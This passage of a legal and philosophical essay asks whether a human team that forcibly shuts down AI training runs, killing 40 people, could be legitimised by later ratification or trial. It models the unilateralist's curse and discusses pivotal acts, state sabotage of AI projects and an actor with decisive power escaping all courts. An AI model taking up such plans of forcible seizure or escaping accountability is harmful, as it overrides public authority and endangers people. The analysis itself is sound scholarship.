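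But the Japanese Americans still cared about liberty, and they lost it because other people approved of taking it away. Waiting for calm would also be hard after the shutdown, because it gains only six months. The most urgent vote would take place while people still feared the next training run and strongly wanted to believe that stopping the last one had been worth the harm.

The quality of the approval also depends on what the public knows. The power-seeking team in D could receive the same thanks as the team in A, but Gross makes full disclosure a condition of ratification, so a vote obtained by hiding the motive would not count. In B, people grateful to be alive might forgive the team's panic without noticing that 40 people had died unnecessarily, since they are unlikely to look closely at what else the team could have done.

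### Which public would decide

Gross writes about officials who act in the name of a particular nation, which can then judge them. A shutdown affects people in nearly every country, and they have no common legislature.

The team's own country could pardon it under its own law, but any other country whose citizens died could still prosecute. If the team's employer gained six months on foreign rivals, the team's country may have gained too, in which case its legislators would be judging an act that benefited them. By Lincoln's test, they also could not ratify the closure of computing centres abroad, because they had no power to order it. If the emergency actor were a government that controlled its legislature, ratification by that legislature would have no value.

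A worldwide referendum would include more people, though it is hard to imagine anyone organising one. It would also let billions of survivors outvote the families of the 40. People who lose an ordinary election usually have good reasons to accept the result, because they had a chance to persuade the others beforehand and can try to reverse it at the next election. The families had no chance to persuade anyone before the shutdown, and no later vote could reverse the deaths.

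Each vote of approval should be judged by whose complaints it can settle. A country can give up its right to prosecute and its claim for lost tax revenue. An injured shopkeeper can give up his claim for compensation, but his government should not give it up for him without paying him. Approval from a country where many of the victims lived would mean more than approval from one that suffered only a day of failed card payments, because the first country had more reason to object. Its approval still could not bind its neighbours.

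The American constitution is a better precedent for the idea that later approval creates authority. Critics of the 1787 convention that drafted it said the convention had exceeded its instructions. James Madison denied this, but added that even if the critics were right, people should accept the constitution if it would serve them well. Later approval did give the constitution authority, whatever the convention's faults. But the delegates had only written a proposal, which had no force until the states ratified it. If the states had refused, the old arrangements would have continued.

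Refusing to ratify the shutdown would not restore anything to the 40. The public could punish the team, but it could no longer choose whether the shutdown should happen. Jefferson's guardian is in an easier position because the child can disavow a bad purchase and leave the guardian with the bill, which is not possible with a death.

If governments met one month into the shutdown, they could still reopen the computing centres or, where they had the power, pass laws to keep them closed. Such laws would give the remaining five months public authority, even though the first month had none. A team that took the public's judgment seriously would ask for this decision as soon as possible and obey it.

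In variant A, obeying a decision to reopen might mean letting everyone die. A defender of the team could say the team should refuse, for the same reason it was right to act. That may be correct, but it gives up the argument from ratification, because someone who will accept only one answer is not relying on the public's judgment to make the shutdown legitimate.

### Survivors' gratitude and the consent of the dead

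Later gratitude can't replace consent, because gratitude is a judgment about how things turned out, and consent determines who gets to decide. Suppose a surgeon gives a blood transfusion to a patient who has refused one, and she later says she is glad to be alive. She means it, and she may decide not to sue. But the surgeon still overrode her refusal, and he would have no right to do the same to the next patient who refuses.

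An unconscious patient is a harder case. Nobody can ask her for consent, so doctors reasonably do what they think she would want. Jefferson relied on a similar idea when he wrote that he had done for the people what they would have done for themselves "had they been in a situation to act". In the shutdown case, the team may have had a good reason for secrecy, but it cannot compare the public to an unconscious patient, because the public was able to answer.

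The survivors are also a biased sample, because the 40 people the shutdown killed cannot say whether they approve of it. To correct for this, a defender of the team could ask what all eight billion people would have agreed to beforehand, when nobody knew who the 40 would be. On average, each person faced a one in 200 million chance of dying in the shutdown, and would certainly have died without it. Almost anyone would have accepted those odds, including the 40 who died.

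This argument is much better than an appeal to gratitude, because it gives the dead the same weight as everyone else. It is a strong reason to think the shutdown in A was reasonable even from their point of view. But a hospital patient who depended on one of the computing centres faced far more danger from the shutdown than a farmer who had never used the internet. The patient might still have agreed, since she too would have died in the catastrophe, but she could fairly have asked for a backup system first.

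The average person might also have agreed to the risk but not to letting this team impose it. People who would let an elected government order a shutdown might not let one AI company's employees shut down its competitors. Even when imagined consent shows that a bargain was fair, it doesn't show that people gave anyone the authority to impose it. In variant C the bargain was bad, because everyone bore a small risk of death and got nothing in return. People might have accepted it if they had seen the same mistaken evidence. That helps to show that the team was reasonable, but the people who died still got nothing in exchange.

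The families cannot consent on behalf of the dead either. The mother can forgive the team for taking her son from her. She can also say that he would have wanted the team to act, and she may well know this better than anyone else. But he had his own claim not to be killed, and she cannot give up that claim for him.

### Authority granted beforehand

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a way to grant emergency powers without letting them become permanent. As Dyzenhaus describes it, the legislature would have to endorse a state of emergency soon after the government declared it, and then renew it at short intervals. Each renewal would require a larger majority, so a smaller minority could end the emergency each time. Opposition parties would have a majority on the committees that saw secret intelligence, and people harmed by emergency measures would receive compensation.

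Dyzenhaus is sceptical of this too. He points out that Ackerman expects little from judges during an emergency because they have failed so often, yet relies on them to object if the government ignores the timetable. The criticism is fair, but with a timetable, everyone would still know when the government had begun to break the rules.

A law of this kind for AI could specify who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need and how long it may last. It could also set up a fund for victims and require hospitals to prepare for a shutdown. People could argue about these terms before anyone was hurt. As the Israeli Supreme Court held about interrogation in 1999, a defence that excuses one person afterwards is no substitute for such a law. Not everyone would agree to the law, and it would give a country no authority over people abroad unless their own governments joined in. Its advantage over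 ratification is that a refusal would come early enough to prevent the shutdown, rather than only leading to somebody's punishment for it.

Locke's best objection is that legislatures can't foresee every danger and may be too slow when one arrives. A training run could become dangerous in a way that no statute had described. But people have discussed the possibility of an AI catastrophe for years, so a legislature that has made no provision for it may have considered the warnings and disagreed with them, rather than failed to foresee it.

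Jefferson's Florida example blurs this distinction. A president who cannot reach Congress in time may reasonably guess what it would say, but one who acts because he expects Congress to stall is closer to overruling it. The shutdown team had to plan, so it may have had time to approach a government in confidence. If it asked and got no answer, it could say it had tried to get permission. If the government refused, a later vote of thanks would show that people had changed their minds, and the team could not claim to have done what the people would have done for themselves.

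## Whether a promise to face trial makes action less dangerous

A trial cannot save the 40 people who die in the shutdown, but the prospect of one could prevent some harmful shutdowns. A team that expected to stand trial might check its evidence again or drop a plan it only half believed in. How many shutdowns this prevents depends on how many teams are able to act and how much their members want to avoid prison.

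### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost a degree. When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overrates it decides for everyone, so harmful steps happen too often. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

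Nobody in the model is selfish, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overrates a painting wins it and pays too much.

In the simplest version of the model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error, and an actor proceeds if the estimate is above zero. If each of N actors has a probability p of proceeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a shutdown has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor proceeds only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With ten actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.841^10, or 82%.

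This assumes that the ten teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that fear AI have often read the same arguments, so they may make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same error, ten teams would be no more dangerous than one, and the figure would fall back to 16%. The true figure is probably between 16% and the one for independent mistakes. But teams that share a mistake are less likely to correct each other.

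The curse applies to AI companies too. If several of them could start a dangerous training run, the one that most underrates the danger will probably start first. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one actor can block something, so it also applies to a shutdown team that says it is only protecting everyone from the most reckless developer. If ten teams could each stop a training run, the most frightened team decides whether it continues, even if the run is safe.

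Acting alone on a mistaken judgment often does little harm, because institutions catch the mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should send it on for testing even if other researchers would not, because later trials are designed to find any dangers. Armstrong thought the unilateralist's curse was most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he counted future AI as all three. A mistaken shutdown has no later stage of testing, and people could start dying before anyone outside the team had seen the team's evidence.

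### Adding a sanction to the model

Suppose that anyone who acts has a chance q of being punished, and that the actor gives the punishment a weight S, measured in the same units as the benefit of acting. The actor now proceeds only if the estimated benefit is greater than q × S. Durlauf and Nagin use a similar product, the chance of punishment multiplied by the length of the sentence, to compare the effects of policing and prison.

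If punishment is certain and has a weight of 1, an actor carries out the harmful shutdown only if their error is greater than 2. A lone actor makes an error that large about 2% of the time, and with ten actors there is a 21% chance that at least one does. The sanction prevents about three-quarters of the harmful shutdowns.

People who think they are saving the world may give prison far less weight. If the weight is 0.01, the figure stays at about 82%. Even 0.01 may be too high. The unit in this model is the size of a typical error, so if teams typically misjudge the value of a shutdown by a million lives, a weight of 0.01 means they dread prison as much as 10,000 deaths. Someone who believed that billions of lives were at stake would probably be ashamed to give their own imprisonment that much weight.

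A punishment also deters little if it is unlikely. If the punishment has a weight of 1 but is only 10% likely, someone carries out the harmful shutdown 77% of the time. A chance that low is plausible, since there may be no court with both the power to try the team and enough evidence to convict it.

| q × S | Harmful act (−1), one actor | Harmful act, ten actors | Good act (+1), one actor | Good act, ten actors |
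|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 82% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 82% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 77% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 2% | 21% | 50% | 99.9% |

### Good acts that nobody carries out

The right-hand columns show how the sanction can deter a beneficial shutdown. If a shutdown would be worth +1 and only one team can carry it out, a sanction of weight 1 that is certain to be imposed cuts the chance that it happens from 84% to 50%. If ten teams can carry it out, at least one still almost always acts.

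The case for a sanction is therefore much stronger when many teams can act. With ten teams, a sanction prevents 62 out of every 100 harmful shutdowns and hardly any good ones. With one team, it prevents 14 out of every 100 harmful shutdowns and 34 out of every 100 good ones. If the harms and benefits are the same size, a sanction is worth having for a lone team only if opportunities for harmful shutdowns are at least two and a half times as common as opportunities for good ones. That may well be true of AI, since a frightened industry could produce many false alarms. But the team in variant A could reply that the harms and benefits are not the same size in its case, because a false alarm kills 40 people and a missed catastrophe kills everyone.

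In the model, a sanction mostly stops acts whose benefits are small or uncertain, which is somewhat reassuring for that team. If a shutdown were worth +3, a lone team facing a certain sanction of weight 1 would still act 98% of the time. But these values are measured relative to the size of a typical error, so a team that could be wrong about billions of lives cannot assume that its act is worth +3 just because billions of lives are at stake.

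Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that an earlier draft of the 2016 paper conceded that, under its advice, Galileo might have had to obey the Church. The published version keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, whose colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. The paper replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters and forget the failures. It adds that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case a bias towards acting alone would have done some good.

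These examples are a poor guide to shutdowns because Galileo, Ellsberg and Snowden only gave other people information. If Galileo had been wrong about the planets, his mistake would not have killed anyone, and other astronomers could have corrected it.

### Caution without a threat

A sanction is only one way to make people more careful. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence, lower their own estimates of an action's value, or follow existing laws or a majority vote even when they disagree. For actors who lower their estimates, the paper calculates that the original estimate should be at least 0.54 before anyone acts if there are two actors, and at least 1 if there are four, assuming that good and bad opportunities are equally common. A sanction of weight 1 that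 was certain to be imposed would therefore make four overconfident teams about as cautious as they should be. Teams that had already lowered their estimates would become too cautious.

Perfectly rational actors would hold back somewhat even without being threatened. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why, using the example of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others probably think publishing is a bad idea, which gives her a reason to doubt her own opinion. But she can't just defer to them, because if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would publish whatever they believed, and their silence would not be evidence of their opinions. The solution is for each scientist who favours publishing to do so only some of the time.

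In the post's example, each of 15 scientists has a first impression that is right 75% of the time. A scientist who favours publishing should then publish with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, the group would still publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all acted on their first impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

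A promise to face trial is no substitute for consulting other informed people before acting. A team that can consult them should do so, even if its members are willing to go to prison afterwards. The promise matters most when the team has a good reason not to consult anyone, or refuses to.

### Deterring the doubtful

A sanction most easily deters people who only just favour acting. In the example, a guaranteed punishment of weight 1 deters about six in seven of the lone actors who would otherwise have carried out the harmful shutdown.

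A promise to surrender might deter them better than the formula suggests. In the formula, making punishment ten times as likely has the same effect as making it ten times as severe. But according to research on crime described by Tyler (2024) in *Perceptual Deterrence*, the likelihood of punishment influences behaviour most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, thinks the certainty of being caught matters most, rather than what happens afterwards. People who intend to keep a promise to surrender know that they will end up in police custody.

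But most criminals who expect to be caught also expect to be convicted, whereas the shutdown team may expect a grateful jury to acquit it. The more strongly the team believes in the danger, the more confident it will be of an acquittal. Those who most overrate the danger will therefore most underrate the chance of punishment, so the threat is weaker for the people who most need deterring. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical model of how people respond to an authority that punishes dissent, similarly assumes that people act on their own estimates of the authority's tolerance, severity and surveillance, which may be wrong.

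A perfectly accurate court would therefore deter less than one might hope. It would acquit anyone who was right about the danger, like the team in A, but a team in C that was certain of the danger would also expect to be acquitted and so would not fear a trial.

### Screening out people who want power

Bostrom and his co-authors assume that everyone acts for the common good, so their analysis doesn't cover the team in variant D, which wants power. People who want power weigh prison against their own future rather than against billions of lives. Ten years in prison could deprive them of most of what they hoped to gain, so the prospect of a trial should deter them much more than it deters an honest team. If it did, outsiders would also have more reason to trust the teams that still acted.

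The promise alone achieves none of this, because the team in D can make it as easily as the team in A. Only a trial that the team cannot escape will deter people who want power, since power helps people escape trials. A government may find a team with a six-month lead over three rivals too valuable to prosecute, and no court might be able to try someone who had carried out a pivotal act. Screening therefore works worst for the largest acts, where keeping the wrong people out matters most.

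Companies could make the promise harder to exploit by agreeing to give up any gains from the action, because those gains matter far more to an ambitious team than to an honest one. For example, a company's charter could give a public body control of any lead the company gained through its staff's unlawful acts. The company would have to adopt this rule before the shutdown, since a team that had just gained a six-month lead might not agree to it.

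### Attracting martyrs

Some people, like Wynd Kaufmyn, want a trial for the publicity. She had only blocked a door, but someone planning a far more harmful act might also see the courtroom as a platform, or prison as proof of devotion, which would make S negative for them.

Suppose one of the ten actors is a would-be martyr, for whom a trial that is certain to happen has a weight of −0.5, while for the other nine it has a weight of 1. The martyr carries out the harmful shutdown 31% of the time, up from 16% without the trial. The chance that at least one of the other nine does so is 19%, which brings the chance that anyone does to 44%. The trial is still worth having, because that chance would be 82% without it, but the martyr, who is attracted by punishment, is now the person most likely to act.

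Researchers who study political violence call people who make extreme sacrifices "devoted actors". *What Sustains Wars* describes them as sharing sacred values with a group they feel united with. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. Regions associated with weighing costs and consequences were less active when the supporters said how willing they were to fight and die for sacred values than when they answered for other values. One of these regions became active when they saw that their peers disagreed with them, at least among those sensitive to their peers' opinions.

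It would be unfair to assume that people who fear AI resemble them. But if the finding holds for other devoted actors, friends who disapprove of a plan may do more to stop a would-be martyr than the threat of a long sentence does.

Harsh punishment could even create more martyrs. *You can't trust violence*, by a campaigner against AI risk who opposes violence, suggests as a hunch that movements usually turn violent because someone has violently oppressed their members. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* reports that past violence against new technologies has tended to follow when people thought institutions were closed to their complaints. Both are reasons to let defendants explain themselves at trial. Silencing them may affect their supporters more than their arguments would have.

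### What an expected pardon does

A team that expects a pardon has less to fear from a conviction. If it thinks a pardon is 90% likely, a certain conviction becomes a 10% chance of punishment, and the chance that one of the ten actors carries out the harmful shutdown goes back up from 21% to 77%. Gross thought that uncertainty about later approval would restrain officials, but a team that is convinced it will save everyone is unlikely to doubt that people will approve.

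A sentence ten times as severe would make up for the pardon in the formula, but probably not in practice, because severity seems to deter so little. *Five Things About Deterrence*, from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, also denies that harsher sentences "chasten" the people who receive them. Sentences can also only be made so severe.

If people expect pardons, a promise to face trial also stops screening out those who want power. Governments grant pardons, and a team with a valuable lead in AI has something to offer in return. If the honest team in A has given up its lead and has nothing to trade, it may find a pardon harder to get than the team in D. Would-be martyrs are the least affected because they never feared prison. The prospect of a pardon might disappoint them, but few would give up their plans because of it.

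### Critch on the danger of merely intending to act

A company might plan for a shutdown years before it sees any particular danger. Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. He was writing about companies that hope to build a safe and very capable AI first, and then use it to force every other project to stop.

Some of the harm would occur inside the company, which would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expected such staff to cooperate badly with outsiders and, as the company grew, to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they ever had the power to act, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that a chief executive should be nervous about employing such people, because they might one day decide that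 the greater good required acting against the company.

The rest of the harm comes from rivals. Employees change jobs, so rivals will eventually hear about the plan. A cautious company that wants to spend six more months on safety tests can accept the delay if finishing second only means losing some customers. But if the winner will destroy its project, the company may skip the tests or start planning a pivotal act of its own. Critch also expected rivals to fear for their physical safety, and thought that frightened people would take more risks.

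AI companies might also become more secretive. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that they would respond to violence by classifying their research, cancelling outside audits and removing protections for whistleblowers. Fear of sabotage could plausibly have some of the same effects. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a training run was dangerous, so their estimates would contain larger errors and the unilateralist's curse would get worse.

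### Whether a promise of trial would reassure rivals

A promise to stand trial would partly reassure rivals. People who expect to answer in court for every injury have a reason to avoid causing injuries and to avoid shutting down a project on weak evidence. A company confident that its own work was safe might therefore worry a little less.

A promise to face trial would not help a company that was afraid of losing the race, because the trial would come after its project had stopped, and sending the culprits to prison would not restore the lost months. The promise could even make matters worse. A company that promises to stand trial if it ever shuts down a rival tells its rivals that it might shut one down, and people who are willing to go to prison for a plan are more likely to carry it out.

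Rivals would also have to believe the promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that when one party makes a commitment alone, a conditional commitment, which depends on what happens, is usually much harder to construct than an unconditional one. "If we ever shut you down, we will surrender" is a conditional commitment of this kind. The company would have to keep it just after gaining an advantage over everyone who wanted to enforce it, and a company cannot promise that its employees will turn up in court.

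According to the same paper, several conditional promises can add up to a joint commitment. If each company promised not to prepare for a shutdown as long as the others didn't either, they would all have less reason to hurry. Checking that everyone had kept the promise would be difficult, but the commitment would at least address the rivals' fears.

### The best reply for defenders of such plans

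Defenders of pivotal acts can say that Critch compares their plan with a world in which someone else deals with the danger, when nobody else will. One reader of his first post objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care about AI gains nothing by saying that the United Nations should handle it.

Yudkowsky made a related objection to Critch's idea of a network of states and companies that could shut down rogue AI. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. A process shared among many institutions might need as much force as a single act, and might sound gentler only because nobody has described that force.

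Another reader, replying to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguished two meanings of "safer". A choice can be safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster, or because a disaster is less likely to follow, whatever the cause. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a company that gives up any idea of a shutdown will not frighten its rivals, but this is no help if one of them builds an AI that kills everyone. The reader also worried that a taboo on discussing pivotal acts would leave people to improvise one at the last minute.

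A promise to face trial has a purpose even if it reassures no rival, because it can be part of a public plan. A company that planned openly, instead of improvising in secret, could say what evidence it would require before acting, let critics look for mistakes and commit itself to answering for the result. If a shutdown is ever necessary, it is surely better for people to have argued about it for years beforehand.

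The strength of the reply depends mostly on whether anyone else can be persuaded in time. Critch agrees that AI could cause extinction, and that some project will probably cause it if the world lets unsafe projects continue. But he thinks a company close to success could show its systems to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate AI. In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a critic of pivotal acts compares AI to a nuclear power station, which is safe mainly because it has many layers of protection, even though heroic firefighters can occasionally save it. A defender answers that we can learn little about AI from this pattern, because AI may be unlike anything that came before.

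Yudkowsky's own experience gives Critch's side some support. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he wrote that he was amazed when politicians seemed to change their proposal on data centres because of what he had told them. One amendment is much less than a worldwide ban, but a company preparing to act alone would have had less reason to talk to those politicians, and they would have had less reason to trust it.

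Critch mainly objects to planning by AI companies, and the defenders' reply is also a better argument for planning by governments. Governments could discuss a shutdown for years, as the defenders want, and publish their conditions for one. A developer that complied with those conditions would not need to rush to finish before a rival lost patience.

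## Which court could try the actor, and on what evidence

Any police force that knew where the shutdown team worked could arrest it. The team has gained six months on three rivals, but it has no army, and a judge who imprisoned its members would have little to fear from them. Someone who had carried out a pivotal act could be much harder to try, because an actor able to stop every AI project in the world, and keep them stopped, could probably stop a police force too. Such an actor would stand trial only if it chose to, and could end the trial at any time.

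Courts usually try powerful people after they have lost their power. *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026) reported that Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, pleaded not guilty on 30 November 2026 to charges over killings in his campaign against drug users and dealers. He had left office in 2022, and his successor's government handed him over to the court. An actor with a permanent lead in AI might never have a successor who could do the same.

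### Why a promise made beforehand may not hold

A company loses little by promising, before it acts, to surrender afterwards, but keeping the promise could mean giving up everything it has gained. Suppose the actor counts going to prison as a loss of 10, and the penalty for refusing to surrender as a loss of 30 if other people can impose it. An actor who cares only about these losses will surrender if the chance of enforcement is more than one in three. A six-month lead barely changes that chance, but decisive power brings it close to zero. Threatening a heavier penalty doesn't help then, because no one can impose that either.

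The political scientist James Fearon described a similar problem in explaining why states go to war. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later. But its neighbours know that nobody will be able to enforce the promise, so they may prefer to attack while they still can.

Promises also fail without anyone acting in bad faith. A government may lose an election and be unable to keep the promise it made. An honest actor may decide that it has to stay free because the danger isn't over, and an actor that wanted power would give the same reason.

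### National courts, pardons and presidents

A national court is the obvious place to try the shutdown team, since it can compel witnesses to appear and convict people of ordinary crimes such as homicide. But the country's government may prevent a trial or undo the result. An American president can pardon federal offences but not state offences. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court majority treated the pardon power as beyond restriction by Congress or review by the courts. If a president pardoned the team because its leader was useful to him, no judge could reverse the pardon on that ground.

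The case was about whether prosecutors could try a former president for official acts. The majority held that he has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the prosecution poses no danger of intruding on the executive branch. The justices listed command of the armed forces among a president's duties, so a president who ordered a strike on a foreign computing centre would have a strong claim to immunity.

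The majority feared that the prospect of prison would make presidents too cautious, which is a reasonable worry about any sanction on a lone actor. But under the ruling, judges may not consider a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use immune acts as evidence of other crimes. If the actor in variants A and D were a president, a court might therefore be unable to distinguish the two variants.

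A defence such as necessity is an answer to a charge, but the majority described immunity as an entitlement "not to have to answer" in court. Immunity therefore removes the duty that a trial is supposed to enforce. Congress and the voters could still demand an explanation, but the families of the 40 could not get one from a criminal trial. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent quoted by PBS that the decision "reshapes the institution of the Presidency".

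Foreign courts don't have to follow that ruling, but international law generally protects serving heads of state from prosecution in other countries' courts. A foreign judge would also have no way to arrest one who stayed at home.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague gives presidents no such protection. Under article 27 of its governing treaty, the Rome Statute, holding office neither exempts anyone from responsibility nor reduces their sentence. Article 29 removes time limits, so an actor who lost power after 30 years could still face trial.

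The International Criminal Court tries only four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The shutdown team's act is almost certainly none of them. Its members did not attack a civilian population as such, they were not fighting a war, and only people who control or direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression. Article 22 of the court's statute forbids judges to extend a crime's definition by analogy. *Persecution by Other Means* (Freeman, 2026) describes a possible case over the Mexican government's treatment of journalists as the first test of the court's policy on cyber operations. Even there, the suggested crime is persecution, which was in the statute long before the policy.

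A government that bombed a foreign computing centre would come closer to the court's jurisdiction, since the statute lists bombardment as an act of aggression. The attack would also have to be a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter, and the court cannot try nationals of states outside the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia, for aggression. If the strike began or took place in an armed conflict, the court could consider war crimes instead, and it can try a non-member's nationals for those if they acted on a member's territory. One such crime is launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

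Article 31 sets out the defences without calling them justifications or excuses. Self-defence requires an imminent and unlawful use of force, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. Duress is more promising because it covers threats of imminent death from circumstances beyond the person's control, including threats to other people. The response must be necessary and reasonable, and the person must not intend to cause a greater harm. A leader in variant A might meet these conditions if the judges accepted that the danger was imminent.

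A leader in variant C would have more trouble, because there was no threat. Under article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Someone who wrongly believed the catastrophe was coming still meant to carry out the attack. The judges could look for a defence elsewhere in the law they apply, but the statute itself protects careful people who make mistakes much less than the Model Penal Code does.

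The court also depends on states that may have reason to obstruct it. According to *US rights groups sue Trump over ICC sanctions* (2026), the American government, which rejects the court's authority, has imposed travel bans and asset freezes on several judges and prosecutors. It has since sanctioned the court itself, and in the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, representatives of the member states called for the sanctions to be lifted immediately. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) discusses how the court could end its reliance on American technology. Ending that reliance would be even more urgent if the defendant ran the company that stored the court's files.

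### When one state sabotages another

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the methods they consider, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. Suppose a government secretly disables another country's AI project and 40 people die.

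The government might claim self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is not aggression. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which would rule out self-defence. Their view fits existing law better, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But Corn and Jensen were writing about AI competition in general, and a training run that was about to kill everyone would be a harder case.

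The attacking government may not need a defence. Corn and Jensen found no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. They thought some operations might break neither the ban on force nor the ban on coercive intervention, although 40 deaths would make that much harder to argue. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union take the stricter view that any unauthorised access to another state's computer infrastructure violates its sovereignty. The victim's chance of winning could therefore depend on which view the judges accepted.

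The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot convict anyone. It could order the attacking state to pay compensation, unless the judges accepted a plea of necessity and decided that nothing was due. Victims' families would have to rely on their own government to bring the claim, and it might drop the case in exchange for a trade agreement.

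Covert sabotage raises a more basic problem, because the victim may not know whom to sue. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their form of deterrence does not depend on identifying the saboteur, since the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss. That is a sensible reply to doubts about whether the deterrent would work, but it means the system could work as intended without anyone ever being identified as a defendant.

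Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres were different because the Revolutionary Guard openly claimed them (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Lawyers writing for Just Security could therefore ask whether the centres were lawful military targets and what precautions the attacker owed to civilians. Open attacks like these are easier to bring to court than covert sabotage, but they are also more likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become too secure for covert sabotage, states would have only missile threats left, which would be dangerously unstable.

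An American president who ordered covert sabotage might escape trial in every existing court. He would have a strong claim to immunity at home, the ICC could not try him for aggression, and the country he targeted might never prove who was responsible.

### A special tribunal or a truth commission

Governments could create a tribunal for the case, with judges from several countries and the power to hear every family's claim. For the trial to be fair, the tribunal would have to apply law that existed at the time of the act. For the shutdown team, that would probably mean the ordinary law of homicide and criminal damage. The tribunal would also need custody of the defendants. The Allies could try German leaders at Nuremberg because they had already defeated Germany.

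A truth commission gives up some punishment to get a fuller account. South Africa's commission could grant amnesty to people who disclosed everything about politically motivated crimes they committed under apartheid. This might suit the team in variant A, because many people want its explanation more than its imprisonment. But some victims' families want a trial. Relatives of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody, challenged the amnesty law in court and lost.

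Amnesty also attracts only people who fear prosecution. P. W. Botha, a former president, refused to appear before the commission. An actor with decisive power wouldn't need amnesty, so it would have even less reason to tell the truth in exchange for it.

### Proving a catastrophe that never happened

There will be no catastrophe if the shutdown works, or if the training run was harmless anyway. Suppose well-informed people thought beforehand that the run had a 2% chance of killing everyone. The absence of a catastrophe after the shutdown gives them no reason to change that estimate, because they would see the same outcome whether or not the run was dangerous. A court that sees 40 deaths and no catastrophe therefore can't tell from the outcome alone whether the shutdown was a successful rescue or a needless crime.

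The standard of proof could decide the case. A jury asked whether the catastrophe would probably have happened would have to answer no, since 2% is far below half. Yet a 2% chance of eight billion deaths means 160 million deaths on average, four million times the number the shutdown caused. The jury should instead decide whether the evidence showed a risk large enough to justify the harm. Someone would still have to defend the 2% estimate, which can't be checked against a record of past human extinctions because there have been none.

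After the shutdown, investigators could still study saved copies of the unfinished system, the developer's own safety tests and any warnings from its staff. They could not complete the training run to see what happened, because that would repeat the danger. If the team had destroyed the system, it would have destroyed the best evidence for and against its own defence. The developer also has a reason to hide signs of danger, since it might owe the families compensation. A court should therefore secure both sides' records as soon as possible.

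Even complete records might not distinguish A from C. They could show that the team had checked its evidence and considered milder steps, which would help distinguish A and C from B. Plans for using the six-month lead might reveal D. A finding about how the team decided would be enough to determine most of what it owes, but the families would still not know whether the deaths had saved anyone.

### What the court in Oakland would not hear

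Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a court may treat evidence about extinction. Musk, who helped found the company, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose and called Stuart Russell as an expert witness. OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony as "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Decoder pointed out that Russell and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

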